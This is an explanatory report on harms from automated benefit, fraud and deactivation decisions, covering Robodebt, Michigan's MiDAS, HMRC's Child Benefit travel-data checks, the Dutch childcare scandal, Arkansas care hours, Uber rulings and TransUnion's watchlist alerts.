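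Under the settlement, people who repaid an unlawful debt can generally receive A$1,750 without proving further loss. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone in these groups may instead ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. For the first time, some relatives of people whose deaths the debts helped to cause can also claim. People who received a letter and sent in income details that DHS then used get nothing, even if they spent a long time finding their payslips.

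About 125,000 people registered. The fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individual ones from mid-2028, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026 by Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS. Someone whose income DHS averaged in 2016 may therefore wait 12 years for full compensation. The government has promised to exempt the payments from tax and from benefit income tests, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

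### Who answered for Robodebt

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) recounts that the anti-corruption body decided in June 2024 not to investigate, essentially because it thought an investigation would add nothing of value. It reversed that decision and opened an investigation in April 2025.

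In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services staff in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither is likely to face trial. According to the Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the evidence admissible in a criminal court, which excluded the officials' key admissions to investigators, was not enough to prove an offence.

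The body cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison, who had become prime minister in 2018. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that investigators blamed the departments for his failure to spot the misleading advice. The Royal Commission was harsher, finding that he knew the proposal still relied on averaging and had read only weeks earlier that it needed new legislation, but did not ask why that warning had disappeared. The two findings are compatible, since a minister can fail in his duty without being corrupt.

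No court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance. Justice Beach, who had to decide only whether the settlement was fair, thought the case against the officials was stronger from 2017 onwards and that it would have been easy to hold the government liable for what they did. An expert quoted in SBS News' *$548.5 million* calls the settlement "accountability avoided". The criticism is fair, but a trial would have delayed payment further and the claimants might have lost.

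The Royal Commission also recommended changes to automated decisions in general. A summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2023) lists a clear route to review, plain explanations on departmental websites, publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and a body with power to audit such systems. The recommendations do not require a person to approve each decision. Given what staff did in the manual version of the scheme, publishing the averaging rule would probably have protected more people than requiring such approval.

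### From a mismatch to a fraud finding in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with wages and accused people of fraud because of it. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided fraud cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, and included claims dating back to 2007.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described the process as the claimants alleged it. MiDAS compared a claimant's statements with employers' records and opened a case when they conflicted. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software spread them evenly over the weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and was then laid off, she would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including those for which she had truthfully claimed benefits.

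The agency then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, or chose an answer that the software treated as a sign of guilt, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud.

Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch nor an unread message is evidence of intent. A claimant may make an honest mistake, an employer may file the wrong figure, or, as in the example, both may have reported correctly. Under Robodebt, the Australian government at least claimed only that people owed money, although its 10% penalty was based on the assumption that they had failed to report income.

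The Michigan agency could demand the benefits back together with a penalty of four times their value, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a bill of $5,000 before interest. If the claimant did not appeal in time, the agency could take money from their wages and tax refunds. Northern Express reports that Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits in 2013 while underemployed, received a bill for almost $9,000 and later cleared her name.

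People accused of fraud needed to know the reasons to appeal effectively, but in April 2016 Michigan's auditor found that the state unemployment agency needed to do more to explain its accusations, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that poor notices in 2014 kept people from appealing on time. The auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, though this figure doesn't measure how many of the findings that were never appealed were wrong.

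### How many findings were wrong

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and later reviewed its findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 93% of the automatic findings covered by the review were wrong. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, the reviewers overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 findings. A reversal meant that the claimant had not committed fraud, though some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake.

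The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff had been involved. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). About half the findings had yet to be reviewed, so the final rate may have been different. In 72% of the reversals the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages, and staff had evidently accepted the averages, as they had in Australia's manual programme.

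Published totals for the affair vary because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 53,633 | Cases that MiDAS flagged as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015 |
| About 50,000 | Cases the agency said in early 2017 that it was reviewing |
| About 48,000 | Roughly 20,000 automatic findings plus 28,000 with some staff involvement |
| About 40,000 | Residents affected by the cases under review |
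| At least 20,000 | People the agency had wrongly accused, going by the review of automatic findings |

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) gives figures of 50,000 cases and 40,000 residents, an average of slightly more than one case per person. The totals of 40,000 and 48,000 therefore do not conflict, because the first counts people and the second counts findings. Subtracting the 22,427 automatic findings from the 53,633 flagged cases leaves about 31,000, some 3,000 more than the agency's figure for cases with staff involvement. The published numbers do not account for the difference.

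Neither total is the number of people falsely accused, though both are often presented that way. The agency had overturned 27,837 findings by May 2017 and still had thousands to review. When it finished, its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, announced more than $20.8 million in refunds.

### Bauserman and Cahoo

Claimants also sued for damages, because repayment did not make up for a bankruptcy or a year without a tax refund. Grant Bauserman and others sued the agency in the state courts in 2015, arguing that it had taken their property without due process. The agency replied that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit began when the agency took somebody's money, rather than when it issued the fraud notice. This mattered because many people first learned of the accusation when the agency took their money.

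Michigan had no statute that allowed such people to claim damages, but in 2022 the same court ruled, by four votes to three, that they could do so under the state constitution alone. Later that year the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle, and a court gave final approval early in 2024. Divided equally among 40,000 people, the sum would have been $500 each before lawyers' fees.

The claimants in *Cahoo* sued individual officials and the companies that helped build MiDAS in the federal courts. In 2019 the appeals court allowed their main claim to proceed. It held that people have a clearly established right to notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes their property, and that officials could not defeat the claim at that stage by blaming the software. But the claimants still had to link particular defendants to what had happened to them, and in 2023 the court ruled for the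 officials and companies still in the case. The public ultimately paid, through the state's settlement. Bridge Michigan reported that the state awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

### What a careful reviewer would have caught

Michigan's error rates were 93% for software and 47.5% for cases with some staff involvement. Cases were not assigned at random, so the difference doesn't establish that staff prevented about half the errors. It is more likely that staff received different cases, perhaps ones in which the claimant had answered the questionnaire. If both groups had begun with the same mix of honest and dishonest claimants, staff would have had to clear about 94% of the honest ones and none of the dishonest ones to produce the difference. That is unlikely, because staff were still relying on averaged wages. "Some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything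 from a full investigation to one click.

The agency's later review of the automatic findings is in some ways better evidence. Trained staff re-examined 22,427 files and overturned all but 1,462 of the findings, so a person who checked could see that most of them were weak. But those reviewers were working under public pressure, after a scandal that led them to expect mistakes. In 2014, a caseworker with a full queue and managers who trusted the new system might have approved many of the same findings.

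Australia has no comparable error rate. The Royal Commission could establish from documents and sworn testimony how the averaging rule worked, who knew that it was legally doubtful and who concealed this, but not what each claimant earned in each fortnight. The government refunded debts calculated by averaging because it had no proof of them, whether or not the person had been overpaid, and the settlement has a separate category for people who owed at least as much as the government had taken. A call to the warehouse worker's employer would have cleared him, but nobody knows how many of the 433,000 people were in his position.

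## Audits of benefits stopped or cut by data matches, scores and formulas

In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped paying Child Benefit to parents it suspected of having emigrated, although payroll records it already held could have cleared thousands of them. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, and with some exceptions a parent must live in the UK to receive it. Parents are supposed to report a move abroad. If they don't, the payments can continue for years, because HMRC may not hear from a family between the first claim for a baby and the child's 16th birthday.

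To find these parents, HMRC matched its claimants with flight records from the Home Office, the interior ministry. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, explains that a match meant the records showed a parent leaving the UK and staying away for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office advised HMRC to treat a match only as a starting point for enquiries. The records come mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so a parent who misses a flight can still appear to have left. HMRC also used only flight data at first, so someone who flew to Paris and came home by train could appear to have stayed there.

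### The pilot and the rollout

HMRC tested the idea between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and HMRC dropped 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant's death or a government posting abroad. Experienced staff then looked up the remaining claimants in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages. They found signs that 527 still had a UK job and left their payments alone. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

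HMRC made three changes when the wider rollout began in August 2025. One was to move the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that this was meant to streamline the work, according to the transcript of the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). HMRC told the auditors that the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, so it used temporary staff, and it thought the check was too difficult for them. The check can require staff to judge, for example, whether a payment is a wage or an occupational pension, which a person can draw while abroad.

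The search also went back five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made it more likely that a faulty travel record would cause a match, and that HMRC would question a parent about an absence that had ended before the child was born.

HMRC sent a 14-page letter with 73 questions to parents who had apparently flown to a country in the European Economic Area, and a six-page letter to other parents. It had not tested the longer version or consulted its own customer service specialists about it. HMRC believes that most parents received the longer version but cannot say how many.

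By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 families. The auditors compared the two stages using the results known in April 2026.

| Outcome | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
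| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible families whose payments HMRC suspended | 1,411 | 14,156 |

In the rollout, 59% of families were eligible or passed the payroll check, compared with 46% in the pilot. Families who passed the check in the pilot never lost a payment, but HMRC had already stopped payments to those who passed it in the rollout. The pilot also caused harm, since 39% of the families it suspended were eligible.

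The cases behind these figures include a mother who did not board her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, as The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports. Another woman missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. The records showed a third woman going to Spain, but she had never been there and had no passport. According to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, she thought HMRC's letter was a scam and ignored it until her payment failed to arrive.

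The errors were most frequent in Northern Ireland, where many people fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, so the Home Office has no record of their return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 families there and found 744 of them, or 90%, eligible. A senior official told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, too few to reveal the pattern. But HMRC could have found out that people in Belfast use Dublin airport without a larger sample. Advice NI, a Northern Irish advice organisation part-funded by HMRC, said it would have pointed out the risk if HMRC had asked, according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*.

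HMRC's data protection assessment had rated the risk of wrong flags "remote" and the severity of any harm "minimal". A separate assessment correctly predicted that the scheme would affect less than 1% of Child Benefit recipients; the 14,000 families affected were about 0.2% of the total. But the share of suspended families who were eligible mattered more, and the pilot had already shown that this could be more than a third.

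### What HMRC's staff decided

HMRC told the auditors that it did not automate decisions to open an enquiry, suspend a payment or end a claim. Staff suspended each payment manually, following guidance, so strictly speaking the scheme had a human in the loop.

However, the staff who suspended payments did not have the information they needed to disagree with the travel record, so at this point their review was close to nominal. After the payroll check moved to the end, the remaining early checks looked for deaths, government postings, closed claims and existing enquiries. None of them tested whether an ordinary parent had come home, and nobody asked the parent before stopping the money. At its busiest, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in a week.

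Staff were more involved later, when they read the evidence parents sent in and decided whether to restore the payments. If a parent did not reply within a month, HMRC ended the claim, with a person making the final decision without having heard from the family.

HMRC stopped the money first partly to get people to reply. An internal report that The Detail obtained mentions "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility" as an effect of suspension. This probably worked, as it did for the woman who had ignored the letter. But a family with two children gets about £45 a week at 2026 rates, so an eight-week suspension would leave it about £360 short until HMRC paid the arrears. To get the money back, parents might need travel tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor.

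### Why 71% became 59%

In January 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that 17,048 of the 23,794 families, or 71%, had proved eligible by the end of December. HMRC had found 1,109 ineligible, and about 5,600 cases were still open. In March he revised the number of eligible families down to 13,700.

The share fell because HMRC had miscounted, including cases that it screened at the start but never opened, according to the summary of Marks's letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The open cases do not explain the fall. The 71% was already a share of all 23,794 families, so further decisions should have left it unchanged or raised it. In a later letter, Marks (2026) restates the end-of-December figures as 12,800 eligible, 1,000 ineligible and 10,000 open. The correct share at the time was therefore about 54%, and it rose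 to 59% by April as HMRC closed more cases.

The scheme looked even worse in December than it was because many cases were still open. Of the cases HMRC had closed by then, 92% or 93% had ended in the family's favour. Eligible parents have good reason to reply quickly, whereas people who have emigrated may never reply, so HMRC reached most of its findings of ineligibility in January and February. Newspapers reported in January that only about 4% of the families had claimed wrongly, but that count was unfinished. Marks warned MPs that the final figure would probably be between 30% and 50%. By 27 July 2026 HMRC had found about 14,400 families eligible and 9,300, or 39%, ineligible, with about 100 cases open.

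*HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, the National Audit Office's press notice for the report, gives a smaller figure of "over 8000" genuine claimants who lost payments without warning. This figure seems to leave out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared, although HMRC had suspended their payments too.

Neither of the final categories is entirely reliable. From late October HMRC let parents confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, and some who had emigrated may have taken advantage of this. The "ineligible" category includes people who never answered. Claimants overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. These reversals probably explain why HMRC first told MPs that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's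 enquiries had found a wrong claim, while the auditors put the share at 61%. A rate of 71% would fall to 61% if claimants overturned 14% of the findings.

### What the dropped check would have prevented

If HMRC had kept the payroll check at the start, and it had removed 12% of all matches as it did in the pilot, HMRC would have avoided suspending about 2,900 families (12% of 23,794). Counting the families HMRC cleared when it brought the check back gives a higher estimate. HMRC told the auditors that it had automatically reinstated about 40% of eligible claimants by mid-November, which would be about 5,600 families. The auditors' own count is 5,327.

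The pilot's rate may be too low for the rollout because of the five-year search. A parent who spent the winter of 2021 abroad and has worked in Leeds ever since would not have appeared in the pilot, but would appear in the rollout and be cleared by the check at once. The count of 5,327 may be too high, because HMRC used a simpler version of the check that gave claimants the benefit of the doubt, and the original version might have left some of these families under suspicion. But the count also leaves out parents with UK jobs who had proved their eligibility in another way before the check returned. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, adds that HMRC could not fully separate families the check had cleared from those that had sent in evidence.

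The true figure is probably between 3,000 and 5,500, but it could fall outside that range. Even at the upper end, about 9,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments. The check can't help parents who are self-employed or have no job, and The Detail reports that these parents make up most cases.

The missing check also explains only part of the difference in precision. If HMRC had removed the 5,327 families before opening any enquiries, about half of the remaining families would have been ineligible, compared with 39% in the rollout and 61% in the pilot. HMRC thinks telephone confirmation explains the lower rate. The five-year search may also have contributed, but the published figures do not show how much each factor mattered.

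### The repairs and the case for the scheme

HMRC stopped opening new cases of this kind at the end of October 2025. It trained the temporary staff to do the simpler payroll check, set up a telephone team, apologised and gave parents four more weeks to reply. By the end of December it had settled 93% of the cases that ended in the family's favour, leaving roughly 1,000 eligible families still waiting. It repaid the missing benefit and, by April 2026, had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. Parents had to ask for compensation and show a financial loss or distress, though HMRC cites the small sum as a sign that few people were badly affected.

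An internal audit found that no senior official had been responsible for the whole scheme. At a workshop in May 2025, staff had decided to move the payroll check without formally assessing the risks. The cross-government board that approved the data sharing did not know about the change, because its rules did not require HMRC to report it. The board had therefore approved the wider use of the data based on a pilot that differed from what HMRC later did.

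HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026, restoring the payroll check at the start and adding ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the flight data. The scheme excludes Northern Irish families who travelled to Ireland. Parents now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and they need to provide two kinds of evidence instead of four. The month's notice would not have helped the woman who mistook the letter for a scam, but it may well protect more families than the payroll check does, because it also gives self-employed parents, who may not appear in payroll records, a chance to reply.

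By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. It had found almost half of the closed cases ineligible. The final ineligible share may be higher, because wrong claims took longer to settle in the first rollout.

The case for the scheme is fairly strong. HMRC estimates that it loses £270 million a year, or 2% of Child Benefit spending, to fraud and error, and unreported moves abroad are among the leading causes. HMRC considered asking every family to confirm its eligibility periodically instead, but that would bother millions of people to find a few thousand. Its other Child Benefit enquiries find a wrong claim in about 50% of cases, so the pilot's 61% was a good result. HMRC predicted from the pilot that the scheme would save £14 for every £1 spent, while the Treasury usually expects at least £3 from such work. The chair of the Treasury Committee called HMRC "cavalier"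 (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*), but also told Marks that MPs did not object to his pursuing fraud and error.

HMRC puts the savings from the 2025 rollout at £60 million. That is about £6,300 for each wrong claim it expected to find, or more than two and a half years' payments for a family with two children. The estimate must therefore include more than one year's benefit, and it depends on how long HMRC assumes the payments would have continued. HMRC had originally forecast savings of £128 million in the first year and about £350 million over five years, but Marks now expects the five-year total to be lower. He proposes to make up some of the shortfall by extending the period the travel search covers, this time with a safeguard to exclude absences from before the family's claim.

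### Flagged families in the Netherlands

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk model, trained on past applications, to estimate how likely a new application was to be incorrect. Like the UK's housing benefit model, it selected cases for people to examine and did not decide them. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they received no information about why an application had scored highly, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

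The missing reason makes it harder to clear someone of suspicion. Suppose an official learns that a mother has claimed more hours of childcare than her job seems to require. He can ask for her employment contract and close the case if it explains the hours. If he knows only that she is high-risk, he has no specific question to ask her and has to search her file for anything that might be wrong.

Officials who checked these files could often find a small mistake, such as a missing signature or a parent who had paid slightly too little of her own share. For years the administration interpreted the law to mean that such a parent could lose her entire benefit for the year. A mother who had received €10,000 and paid the nursery €800 of the €1,000 she owed could have to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted this interpretation until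 October 2019. Human review could therefore make things worse, because an official who found even a trivial mistake had confirmed the flag.

The model also factored in whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory, and it later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality data. Officials might have objected if they had known that a family's score was high partly because the mother was not Dutch, but those who saw only the selected file could not tell.

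The model was only one of the ways families came under suspicion. In 2014 a team of fraud investigators stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because they all used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. People selected these families and treated every customer of the agency as a suspect. It is unclear how many of the scandal's victims the model selected, so the total number of victims is a poor measure of the harm the software did.

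Officials also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which denied them an ordinary repayment plan. The wider scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and criticised legislators and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each wronged parent at least €30,000.

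The Dutch arrangement formally had more human involvement than HMRC's, because an official examined each high-scoring application and could approve it. But the official did not know why the application had been flagged and, until 2019, the law was interpreted in a way that did not let officials respond to small mistakes in proportion.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for aides who help disabled and older people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgment to recommend a number of hours a week. From January 2016, the nurse still visited and collected all the information, using a questionnaire of nearly 300 questions, but a formula set the hours. Software used some of the answers to put the person into one of 23 groups, which determined the hours, and the nurse could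 not change them.

The journalist Colin Lecher described the effects in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (The Verge, 2018). Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of help a week. After her 2016 assessment the formula gave her 32, although her condition had not improved.

The formula sorted people into groups, so a change in a few answers could move someone into a different group and cut many of their hours. Accurate answers could also mislead. One assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot had been amputated. A nurse with discretion would have understood this, but the formula counted it as a sign of good health.

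The software also contained mistakes unrelated to people's answers. One version did not account for diabetes. The state had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. These errors were discovered only after Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and the state had to explain its calculations.

The errors had gone unnoticed because the nurses knew their clients but not how their hours were calculated, and the clients received a number without an explanation. Officials had expected the new system to change people's hours, so a large cut did not seem like a fault. A claimant in the Michigan fraud cases at least knew that she had not committed fraud, but someone in Arkansas who needed 56 hours could not tell whether 32 was a mistake or the new policy.

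Arkansas argued that the formula was fairer than nurses' judgment, which has some merit because two nurses could give different hours to people with similar needs. But the state could have kept most of that advantage by letting nurses change the formula's figure if they gave written reasons, much as Citron proposes for officials. If nurses had repeatedly asked for more hours for clients with cerebral palsy, the coding error might have emerged within months.

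The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order for seven of Legal Aid's clients in 2017, and a trial judge struck down the rule behind the formula in 2018. Both decisions were based on the state's failure to give the public proper notice of the change, so neither decided whether the formula measured people's needs correctly. Arkansas replaced the formula with a different assessment in 2019.

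Of the three cases, the Arkansas cuts most clearly fit the definition of a solely automated decision, even though a trained nurse asked the questions in each client's home. A nurse who had assessed the same woman in 2015 could see that she still needed help getting out of bed, but the nurse's judgment could not change the woman's hours of care.

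## Court and regulator findings against companies

Between 2018 and 2022 the ride-hailing company Uber let software shut drivers out of its app if they appeared to be cheating or got low ratings from passengers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for this. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids software from making decisions alone that seriously affect someone. The authority found that no employee had considered these cases before the drivers lost their income from the app.

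### Uber's deactivated drivers

Uber temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters story based on the decision, gives two examples of what the software was used to detect: unnecessary detours that inflated the fare, and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete. Uber also temporarily deactivated drivers with low ratings, and permanently deactivated them if their ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, attributes both the temporary and permanent deactivations to a process with a "complete absence of human intervention".

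The fraud rule had the same weakness as Michigan's. A location record can show that a driver took a longer route, but not whether he wanted a higher fare or was avoiding a closed road. Somebody could have asked him which it was. A low rating is harder to check because it is an opinion, so the driver has no record to correct. A reviewer could still read the passengers' comments and notice, for example, that most complained about traffic.

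The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It filed a complaint with the French regulator in 2020 and added to it in 2021. The Dutch authority handled the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led to a €10 million fine in 2023, for failing to inform drivers about the use of their data, and a €290 million fine in 2024, for sending the data to the United States without enough protection.

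The 2026 decision also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. This made the first violation worse, because drivers who assume an employee has studied their case have less reason to demand a human review.

Uber rejects the decision. According to Sterling, the company accepts that it suspended some drivers over suspected fraud but says that these suspensions were usually brief and that it made none permanent without human review. It also denies ever automating a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the regulator's finding about low ratings. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber says the regulator examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped.

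Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That would make the fine about €6.5 million per driver. But the count of 126 covers one year out of five and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, who are probably a larger group. The regulator has not published its own count, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

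The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is 1.85% of turnover, and the maximum is 4%, or about €1.78 billion. The GDPR also requires regulators to consider how many people a violation affected, so the number of drivers could still matter on appeal.

Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The company is also contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced.

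Even if the fine is upheld, it will not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

### Symbolic review in Amsterdam

Uber had more evidence of human involvement when it permanently deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined four such cases in 2023 and had to decide whether the human involvement was real.

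Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and sent suspected cases to a risk team in Krakow. The team's instructions required staff to consider facts besides the software's results, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 a lower court accepted this description as proof of meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

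On 4 April 2023 the appeal court reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. Uber had not shown that its staff's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", so in law the software had decided alone. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's complaint that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge these employees had. There was also no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers before closing their accounts. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom staff had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision.

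The fourth driver lost this part of his case because Uber had interviewed him first. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by another law firm, BDK Advokati, the interview made it plausible enough to the court that a person had actually intervened.

The court did not establish what the Krakow staff did with the three drivers' files. They may have studied each one carefully, but Uber had to prove that they did, and it offered little beyond a description of its procedure. This burden is demanding for companies but reasonable, since a driver in London cannot find out how long somebody in Krakow spent on his file.

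An interview is good evidence of review because the driver, like Ruth with her payslips, may know something that is not in the file. But an interview can also be a formality, and a company could respond to the ruling by adding a two-minute phone call to every case. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review", and stressed that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

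The court gave two other judgments the same day, one against Uber and one against Ola, an Indian-owned ride-hailing company. The drivers wanted to know how software allocated rides, set fares and rated them. Ola, for instance, gave each driver a "fraud probability score". The court ordered both companies to explain much of this. It reasoned that although a single fare matters little, Uber's pricing system sets the fare for every passenger a driver carries, and together those fares determine the driver's income.

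The companies argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets and help people evade fraud checks. The court considered it disproportionate to withhold everything, according to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. According to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary, the companies had to name the factors behind a decision and give the general weight of each, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons, but they did not have to publish their code.

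Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to solely automated decisions. If an employee makes the final decision but relies heavily on a score, the driver may have no right to learn how the software produced it. The fourth driver's claim to an explanation of the software also failed, because the court accepted that a person had intervened in his case. Limiting the right in this way gives companies a reason to add a reviewer even if she changes nothing, since they may then not have to explain the software. Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020 and ordered an explanation although the decision was not fully automated.

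The drivers won their case but did not immediately get the information. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling on deactivations and imposed penalties of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

Drivers have since made further claims over pay, which are so far only allegations. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons in a collective claim, accuses Uber of illegally leaving pay and ride allocation to software. Economists working for the foundation estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The foundation obtained the data through drivers' requests for their own records. Drivers who suspect they have lost money are probably more likely to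 make such a request, so the estimate may not hold for Uber's drivers in general.

### TransUnion and the list of terrorists

The US Treasury keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals that American businesses generally may not deal with. In 2002 the credit bureau TransUnion began offering lenders an alert for customers whose names were on the list. Its software compared only first and last names.

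In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ran a credit check, which returned an alert, and a salesman refused to sell him the car, saying his name was on a "terrorist list". Ramirez's wife bought it instead.

A shared name is very weak evidence of identity in a large country. If a thousand Americans share a name with one man on the list, at least 999 of the possible matches are false. TransUnion could have removed many of these by comparing dates of birth. It had reason to know this, because in 2010 a federal appeals court had upheld a verdict against it in the case of Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, whom it had matched with a Colombian born in 1971.

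A salesman at the dealership made the decision, but he had only the alert to go on. Being too careful could lose him one sale, while dealing with somebody on the list could expose his employer to heavy penalties. Under those incentives, even a conscientious reviewer will tend to confirm a false match.

Ramirez requested his credit file, and TransUnion sent it without the alert. In a separate letter, TransUnion told him that his name was a potential match with the list, but left out the required summary of his rights. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters between January and July 2011. They accused TransUnion of breaking the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit files, by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and by sending the information in a defective form. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in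 punitive damages, just over $60 million in total. An appeals court later reduced the total to about $40 million.

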